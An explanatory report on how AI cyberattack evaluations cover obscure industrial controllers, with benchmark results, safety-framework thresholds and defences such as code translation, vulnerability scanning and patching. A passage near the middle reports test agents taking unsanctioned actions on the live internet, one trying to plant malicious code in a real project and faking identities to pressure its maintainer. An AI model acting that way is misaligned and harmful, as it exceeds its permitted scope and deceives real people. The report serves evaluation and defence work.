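Most evaluations use mainstream targets such as browsers, Linux and corporate networks, so anyone judging the danger to a rare controller or operating system has to extrapolate from those results. Attacking skill may be general, which would make common targets a fair proxy. But obscure targets may be harder for AI because it has less documentation and code to learn from, or easier because their defences are weaker. Tests on industrial controllers support a mix of these views. Unfamiliar equipment stopped weaker models, but it had little other protection once a strong model learned to communicate with it.

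### Three views and the evidence each needs

If skill is general, models that do better on common targets should also do better on obscure ones by a similar amount, and evaluators could predict one score from the other. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cautions that a success proves a model can do at least that task, but statistical predictions apply only to tasks drawn from the same set. Browsers and pump controllers may not belong to the same set, so scores on one may not predict scores on the other.

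Testing whether obscure targets are harder requires one model to attempt the same kind of task on a familiar and an unfamiliar platform with similar defences. On the unfamiliar platform, the model lacks training data and may also get less feedback. Keppler and colleagues point out that ordinary test environments often return detailed error messages, and that benchmarks built on them don't reflect the constraints of industrial equipment.

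A few cases support the view that obscure targets are easier, with models succeeding against niche products but failing against hardened software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found serious flaws in tiny Chrome extensions at a time when models were poor at finding unknown flaws in popular software. Mythos Preview built a working remote exploit for FreeBSD but not for Linux. However, the extensions were in JavaScript and FreeBSD's source code is public, so the models had plenty to learn from.

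These views are partly compatible because an attack has several steps. Unfamiliarity makes it harder to communicate with a device, while weak defences make it easier to take control. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 95% chance of communicating with a common device and then a 20% chance of getting past its defences. It succeeds 19% of the time. If its chances for an obscure device are 40% and 80%, it succeeds 32% of the time, so the obscure device is the easier target. If another model differs only in having a 20% chance of communicating with the obscure device, it succeeds there 16% of the time, so the common device is easier. Whether obscurity protects a device can therefore depend on the model.

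### What the controller tests add

PLCBench, which connected four makes of controller to the same simulated processes, comes closest to the comparison needed. The five models read valid data in 118 of 120 attempts on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. GPT 5.5 accounted for 16 of those 24 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 failed in all 72 of their attempts. An evaluation that used only the Siemens and Schneider devices would have found almost no difference between the models at this step.

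Zhou and colleagues had confirmed that the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi set-ups worked, so faulty equipment does not explain the failures. But they cannot attribute the failures to the communication protocol alone, because each protocol ran on only one controller, and the controllers also differed in built-in software and in the free programs available for connecting to them. Beckhoff and Mitsubishi are large manufacturers, so a small manufacturer's controller might be harder still.

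In a separate comparison, the agents reached all the processes through one common protocol on a simulated controller. They changed a relevant value in all 60 attempts, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical devices. Once they had changed a value, they caused lasting harm at similar rates, 50.0% on the simulated controller and 54.7% on the physical devices. Most of the difference between the two set-ups therefore arose while the agents were learning to communicate with the device.

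Apart from their obscurity, little seemed to protect the less familiar controllers from GPT 5.5. In 15 of the 16 attempts in which the model read data from them, it went on to cause sustained harm to the simulated process. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, which made the setup less secure than a well-run plant, but some real controllers also accept unauthenticated commands.

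Weaker models matter because attackers can get them more easily. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI found to be about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It caused sustained harm in five of 48 attempts, all five on the Siemens and Schneider controllers. So a weaker model could already harm a poorly protected process, but an unfamiliar interface stopped it.

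That protection may not last. Zhou and colleagues call unfamiliar interfaces friction rather than a durable barrier. Of the 48 attempts that found the Beckhoff controller's service but could not read its data, 40 used all 100 allowed actions, so some might have succeeded with more. Better tools could also help, as they did in Keppler and colleagues' substation tests.

### How an average hides niche results

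An overall score can hide how a model does on niche targets, even when the evaluation includes them. Suppose a suite has 95 common tasks and five niche ones, and a model solves 76 of the common tasks (80%). If it also solves one of the niche tasks (20%), its overall score is 77%. If it solves four (80%), its overall score is 80%. Quadrupling the success rate on niche targets therefore raises the overall score by only three points.

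Chance alone could produce a difference that size. If the 100 tasks are independent and the model has an 80% chance of solving each, its score will typically vary by about four points from one such suite to another. Reporting the niche tasks separately would solve this problem without extra work.

Testing a model on only a few niche tasks leaves its success rate on such tasks very uncertain. Suppose a model fails all five niche tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the chance of five failures is (1 − p)⁵. This falls to 5% when p is about 45%, so at 95% confidence the model could still succeed nearly half the time. At the same confidence level, ruling out a success rate above 10% would take 29 failures in a row, and ruling out one above 5% would take 59.

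The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent samples of the platforms of interest, which repeated attempts on one device are not. The 72 failed attempts by the three weaker models in PLCBench are strong evidence about two controllers under those test conditions, but weak evidence about any other controller. A single success is easier to interpret because it proves that the model can attack at least one such device.

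### Google DeepMind's method and the cost of porting

If evaluators can run only a few niche tests, they need a way to choose what to measure. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose one based on the time, money and skill an attack takes. They argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI greatly reduces the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot.

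Researchers at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. They then used incident records and experts' estimates of relative cost to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. For each bottleneck, evaluators measure how much AI reduces the time and expertise needed, and the effort of repeating the attack on other targets. They then combine these savings into a score for the model.

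Rodriguez and colleagues tried the approach on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 private challenges. That result is out of date, but the reasoning applies well to porting. The bottlenecks in a port include understanding the platform, finding a usable flaw, making the exploit work and getting a device to test it on. AI has clearly made finding flaws cheaper, but it does not supply the device. Forescout thought its expert could have ported the WAGO exploit more cheaply without AI. How much AI would save a less skilled attacker is unknown.

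A benchmark that measures only exploit writing could therefore show a huge improvement while the total cost of a port barely changed. In the earlier break-even example, $5,000 for equipment and an expert kept the threshold at 500 victims however cheap AI became. Such a benchmark could also understate AI's effect. If exploit writing was the only expensive stage left, a modest improvement in it could expose a whole class of devices to attack.

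When choosing which attacks to include, Rodriguez and colleagues favour types that are common in real incidents. Attacks on niche platforms have been rare partly because porting was expensive, so this criterion tends to exclude the attacks that cheaper porting would make common. Their other criteria, severity and the likely benefit from AI, could still lead them to include such attacks.

The basket also sorts attacks by method rather than target. Its category for unknown flaws includes both Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures. A model's average score for that category would be a poor measure of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

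### What safety frameworks say about targets

AI companies use evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the wording of their thresholds affects what they test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model rated Critical even during development.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk concerns hardened targets. Its High level is broader and, according to TechInformed, covers models that can develop working remote exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into enterprise or industrial networks. The attackers who disrupted American water systems in 2026 used a simpler method, connecting to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's own software. Read strictly, the definition might not cover a model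 that could do the same at hundreds of utilities, because the method isn't complex and the systems aren't well defended. OpenAI may change the wording, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence separately in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into capability tiers. It has still acted on cyber risk by restricting access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

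*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve company policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, bases its cyber threshold on how severe the additional harm from a model's use in high-impact attacks could be. The first version, from 2024, had included a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, which is closer to the danger that niche platforms face.

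The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes the cyber offence risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The risk also includes lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for cyber offence.

| Document | What it says about targets of cyberattacks |
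|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Well-defended systems, or enterprise or industrial networks |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Hardened systems |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | No particular kind of target; the test is severe harm |
| EU code of practice | Critical systems, such as infrastructure |

None of these definitions specifically mentions unfamiliar or little-used systems. Google DeepMind's and the EU's could cover cheap porting, but only if evaluators add up the harm from many small attacks. An evaluator who considers one waterworks at a time may never find harm that counts as "severe" or "large-scale".

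This gap matters less for the strongest models than for those a company considers safe to release with lighter safeguards. OpenAI has already rated both Astra models Critical, so finding that they can also attack old controllers would not raise their rating. But the decision to release a model with lighter safeguards rests on what it failed to do in tests, and a model that cannot break into a modern browser might still be able to take over a neglected device.

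### Proposals for wider coverage

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a modest reform: evaluators would state and defend the assumptions behind their proxy tasks, the tests that stand in for real threats. An evaluator who relied on browser exploits would then have to argue that the results also apply to industrial controllers, and critics could challenge the argument. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from a model of the threat and designing the tests to fit it. A threat model for a small utility with old equipment would lead to different tests than one for a bank.

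Researchers could also test models on unfamiliar platforms. PLCBench lets them add a controller or a process without changing the agent or the scoring, so they can measure how much the platform affects the results. They could also keep some platforms secret, as Irregular does with its scenarios.

Evaluators could also measure how much human help a model needs. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the central question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. By that standard, a finding that a model ported an exploit is incomplete if it leaves out who was guiding the model. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest recording how much expertise a user still needs with AI, for example by noting how complex their instructions must be.

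Governments have advantages in this work because of their access to rare equipment and secret information about threats. AISI has argued that state evaluators can bring national security expertise to their tests. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, has built the Stormbreaker testbed. CAISI also tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. When those agreements began, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the agency would use, so the tests may or may not include niche targets.

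### What wider testing would cost

Getting enough different devices is harder than finding time on them. PLCBench's attempts averaged about half an hour each, so 59 attempts on one controller would take about 29 hours. A failed attempt can also destroy a device, as Forescout found.

Publishing the results could also help attackers. A ranking of the controllers that AI attacks most easily would show them which ones to target, and owners may need years to replace those controllers. Zhou and colleagues plan to release only the code they consider safe, along with a version that runs entirely in software. Testing models for weapons risks offers a precedent for greater secrecy. Anthropic has shared its list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of concern only with selected organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and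 Evaluation* (2025).

For niche platforms, evaluators could publish how many devices of each kind they tested and how often the model succeeded, but give the product names only to manufacturers and governments. Outsiders could then judge the coverage without learning which products are weakest. For a category with only one or two well-known products, even these figures might reveal too much.

Testing capable agents also carries a more direct danger. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

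In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet addresses happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm and cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

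AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported, and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

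Anthropic has had the same problem. It found four other incidents in tests that an evaluation partner had built. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the real internet.

These incidents are especially relevant to tests of niche platforms. An agent working on an unfamiliar device has a greater need for online manuals and tools, so a test without internet access may understate what an attacker could do with the same model. But an agent with access could mistake a similar controller online for its test controller and interfere with a working plant. Evaluators may also find it harder to confirm that a task on rare equipment has a solution, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules.

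PLCBench suggests a compromise. Zhou and colleagues ran the agents in an isolated environment with free software for industrial protocols preinstalled. They also checked that a known method worked on the controllers the agents found hardest. An evaluator could add manuals to such an environment without connecting it to the internet, though someone would have to find them first.

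## Defending systems that obscurity no longer protects

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, both to rewrite old code in safer languages and to find flaws in neglected software. Both tasks became much cheaper in 2026. But a fix protects a system only once its owner installs it, and AI has so far done little to speed up installation on old and industrial equipment. For now, cheap translation probably helps attackers of niche platforms more than it helps defenders.

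### Rewriting old code in safer languages

Programs written in C can read or overwrite memory they should not touch, and attackers often exploit these errors. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, attributes about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems to memory errors in C and C++. The Rust language's compiler prevents these errors, except in code the programmer marks as "unsafe".

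Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to automate the translation of C into Rust. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translated code should be as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Rewriting most old software by hand is too expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Six teams started work in June 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates them using the sets of C programs described in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026).

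Intel, which takes part in the programme, published detailed results in August 2026. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that translates a program one small piece at a time. When tests are available, the tool puts each translated piece into the old program and tests the combined program before moving on.

The evaluation covered 80 TRACTOR projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of them well enough to pass every test, and GPT-5.4 translated 70. When the models had no test results to work from, the totals fell to 73 and 63. Some projects had only one test, so a pass was not always strong evidence of a correct translation.

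Arvinte and Cornelius also translated a 112,000-line program without using its tests, to see how hard the result would be to repair. It compiled and contained no unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately and the model had left several functions empty. After a developer spent eight hours on repairs and $6.50 on further AI use, one command produced exactly the same output as the original. The translation had cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly two cents a line, which is far below $1,000 but doesn't include checking the rest of the program.

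Old programs often lack good tests, and Wallach thinks it is harder to show that two programs behave alike than to translate one. AI can now help by writing tests. Claude Mythos Preview wrote them for 68 small C libraries at a median cost of $4.20 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. They guided the translations about as well as expert-written tests.

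Niche platforms will benefit less from translation into Rust. Software that controls hardware directly cannot consist entirely of safe Rust, and Arvinte and Cornelius note that some devices have no Rust compiler. Translation also doesn't fix design mistakes. It could have prevented the memory error in the WAGO controllers, but probably not the login bypass in the Danfoss one.

The manufacturer also has to do the translation, because a waterworks rarely has the source code for its controllers. That translation must do everything customers rely on, while an attacker may need only one function to work on the new platform.

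### Checking software that nobody has reviewed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its strongest models to search important software for flaws. The company also scans open-source projects itself. In October it began offering free scans to projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic, 2026). The scan reports include proposed fixes, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026).

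The published findings include flaws in niche software such as FreeBSD and open62541, a free program for communication between industrial devices. But an abandoned project has nobody to request a scan, and the service does not cover the closed software inside most controllers.

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for each stage between finding a flaw and fixing it. These are from 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
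|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 were real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown |

A review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is bleaker. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

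The two counts of fixes measure different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that also runs its own search for flaws, explains that 217 counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws. These are 4% and 12% of the flaws reported, respectively. Garrity compared the 217 with all 37,966 findings, but maintainers had not yet heard about most of those.

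He also noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. By the broader count, fixes rose from 421 to 629 in about the same period. In May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. The proportion fixed has since doubled, while the number of reports has tripled.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. That definition doesn't support Garrity's reading of a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

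His complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, judged that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. The other nine were still undecided. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that in September, Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

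Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed. KIberblick says that it verifies every finding first, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it found in 15 projects.

AI can both report vulnerabilities and write fixes for them, though it can't yet fix difficult flaws reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing what the program did. On a controller, an unintended change could stop a pump. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

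### Where a fix stalls

Suppose researchers find a flaw in networking software that a waterworks' pump controller uses, and the software's maintainer fixes it. The controller's manufacturer then has to add the fixed version to its own software, test it and release an update. The waterworks has to hear about the update, know that it owns an affected controller, and find a time to install it.

After the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in 2014, users of web servers and browsers could update quickly, but users of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for manufacturers to release fixes (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). Some products never got a fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

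A fix can stall in several places:

- **No maintainer.** Nobody reads the report. Most developers of the small Chrome extensions with AI-found flaws never replied.
- **No update.** The manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product. Even an active one may find automated repair expensive. An anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security wrote that their team's compiler cost $100,000 per licence, too much to let AI agents compile at will.
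- **No permitted downtime.** The update exists, but the owner cannot install it until the next planned stoppage.
- **An owner who does not know.** In 2017 the credit agency Equifax installed a fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice.

AI could help most with the last of these. Murphy and Stone expect it to identify forgotten machines from network traffic and match them to newly published flaws. Bruce Schneier suggests that AI could also test updates on a simulated copy of a system, which might shorten the wait before a shutdown. But AI cannot remove the need for the shutdown or replace a manufacturer that no longer exists.

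### Organisations that wait until they are attacked

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" to describe organisations with old software, few security staff and slow updates. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone call this neglect a form of security by obscurity, and think it has often been a reasonable gamble because there were far more vulnerable organisations than trained attackers.

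They argue that AI will make the gamble a bad one. Attacks will cost less, need less skill and be harder to trace, and attackers will turn published flaws into exploits sooner. Organisations tend to raise security spending only after an attack. If many do so at once, there will not be enough specialists to hire, and modernising old systems takes years anyway. Two years before its breach, Equifax identified eight weaknesses in how it managed updates, but it had not corrected several of them when the breach happened.

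In 2026, the median delay before attackers first use a published flaw is down to 80 days. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. These figures come from different data, but they suggest that many owners finish patching after attacks have begun.

The attacks on American water systems confirm that small, poorly defended organisations can no longer count on being ignored. But they are weak evidence that AI is the cause, because the attackers needed no exploit. Attackers can still sometimes be traced. Bitdefender linked AI-written malware to APT36 through tools the group was already known to use, though the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers did not name the attackers.

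The Glasswing figures suggest that producing fixes is now a bottleneck for open-source projects, although some of the unfixed reports are recent. Murphy and Stone were too optimistic when they wrote that this stage was not the bottleneck. Their reason was that software makers had met the deadline set by Google's Project Zero team for 96.9% of the flaws it reported.

Large companies are patching faster. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Customers who already struggled to keep up now have more patches to install.

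Murphy and Stone recommend that organisations list all their systems, measure how long updates take and give one manager the authority to act. They also want governments to let people sue careless companies after data breaches, but doubt that this would change much at small organisations, for which they suggest subsidised security audits. An audit would probably help a small utility more than a lawsuit, because it could reveal a controller that nobody knew was exposed.

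### Measures that work without a fix

If a device will never get an update, its owner can still protect it by changing its surroundings. The common ways of doing this do not depend on attackers' ignorance, so easier porting does not directly weaken them.

**Taking controllers off the public internet** stops strangers from connecting to them. Remote staff first log in to a separate, well-maintained system. This would have blocked the route attackers used in the American water campaign, but it does not stop an intruder who is already in the office network, as the Monterrey attacker was.

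**Separating networks** addresses that case. A firewall between the office and the plant allows only the few kinds of traffic the plant needs. The weak points are the systems that have to communicate with both sides, such as the gateway that Claude singled out in Monterrey, so they need the strongest passwords and the fastest updates.

**Manual fallback** limits the damage from a successful attack, as it did at the water treatment plant in Minot. It requires equipment that people can operate without the computers, and enough staff who have practised doing so. It would not have saved the Israeli food producer's compressors. Protecting machinery requires a safeguard that acts automatically, such as a mechanical switch that cuts the power when pressure gets too high.

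**Monitoring behaviour** can work well in a plant because controllers do much the same thing every day. A network sensor can raise an alarm when an unfamiliar computer sends a controller new settings, even if the controller is too old to run security software. But attackers can imitate normal traffic, and a small utility may have nobody to respond to alarms at night. Schneier imagines AI systems that block attacks before they reach unpatchable software. But in a plant, blocking a legitimate command could also be dangerous.

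The earlier break-even calculation shows how these measures can offset a lower porting cost. In the invented example, each attempt costs the attacker $10 and each success brings in $400. Even if porting is free, the attacker loses money on average if fewer than 2.5% of attempts succeed. Network separation and monitoring reduce the success rate, and manual fallback reduces what a victim would pay, but none of these measures deters an attacker who does not need a profit.

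Taking controllers offline mainly protects the owners who do it. If 900 of 1,000 exposed controllers disappear from the internet and porting an attack to them costs $500, attacking the remaining 100 is still profitable if each attempt earns $10 on average.

### Removing attack material from an AI model's training

AI developers can also try to make their models less useful to attackers. Companies that run their own models can restrict who uses them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access in October 2026. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can no longer control who uses it.

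The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit what its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro could do before releasing it in late 2026. It removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, but kept the model's general programming ability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Filtering thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored only 33%, so filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

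The previous model, Kimi K3, was strong in general but weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, which would contain little attack material because Anthropic blocks such requests. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro then received much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. If this explanation is right, a lack of attack material can hold a model back, but better general skills can make up for much of it.

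Filtering exploits out of a model's training data would probably do little to protect niche platforms, because few exploits for them are public. A model porting a program mainly needs to know the new language or device, which it learns from ordinary code and manuals. APT36's translation of a backdoor from Crystal to Zig was mostly normal programming. Removing the manuals as well would make the model less useful to the engineers who maintain the equipment.

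Filtering may have a larger effect when the target is unusual, because a model with no published exploit to copy has to rely on its general understanding of how exploits work, which filtering may weaken. This is a guess, since the coverage of Moonshot's test does not mention results for unusual targets. Filtering also has a drawback for defenders, since Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations check their own software.

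### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Schneier is optimistic about new software. An attacker can use a flaw only until somebody fixes it, and the fix is permanent. If developers have AI check their code before release, the easy flaws may never reach users. Defenders can also share what they find, so one discovery protects everyone who uses the same program. He imagines networks in which AI agents continuously find and fix flaws by themselves.

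He lists several conditions that may not hold. AI has to get better at writing secure code and reliable patches, and customers have to install the patches quickly. Defensive AI systems must also resist manipulation by attackers. Software licences would have to change, because manufacturers currently control when their products receive updates.

Murphy and Stone cite an earlier theory by Garfinkel and Dafoe that supports the same conclusion. A fixed program has a limited number of flaws. When both sides spend little, the attacker is likely to find a flaw that the defender missed, so extra spending by both favours the attacker. When both spend a lot, the defender can find nearly all the flaws. Cheap AI searches act like extra spending by both sides, so they could eventually benefit the defenders of even small projects.

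The theory assumes that defenders can fix the flaws they find, so legacy systems are the exception. Many old devices have no team to update them, and some cannot accept updates. Attackers can use any published flaw in such a device until the owner isolates or replaces the device. Finding more flaws may therefore help attackers more than defenders, although owners can also use the findings to decide which devices to isolate first.

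Plants replace controllers slowly. By NIST's figures, a controller installed in 2026 will usually stay in service until between 2036 and 2041, and some will last beyond 2046. Even if manufacturers started selling much safer controllers within a few years, many plants would still be running the old ones a decade later.
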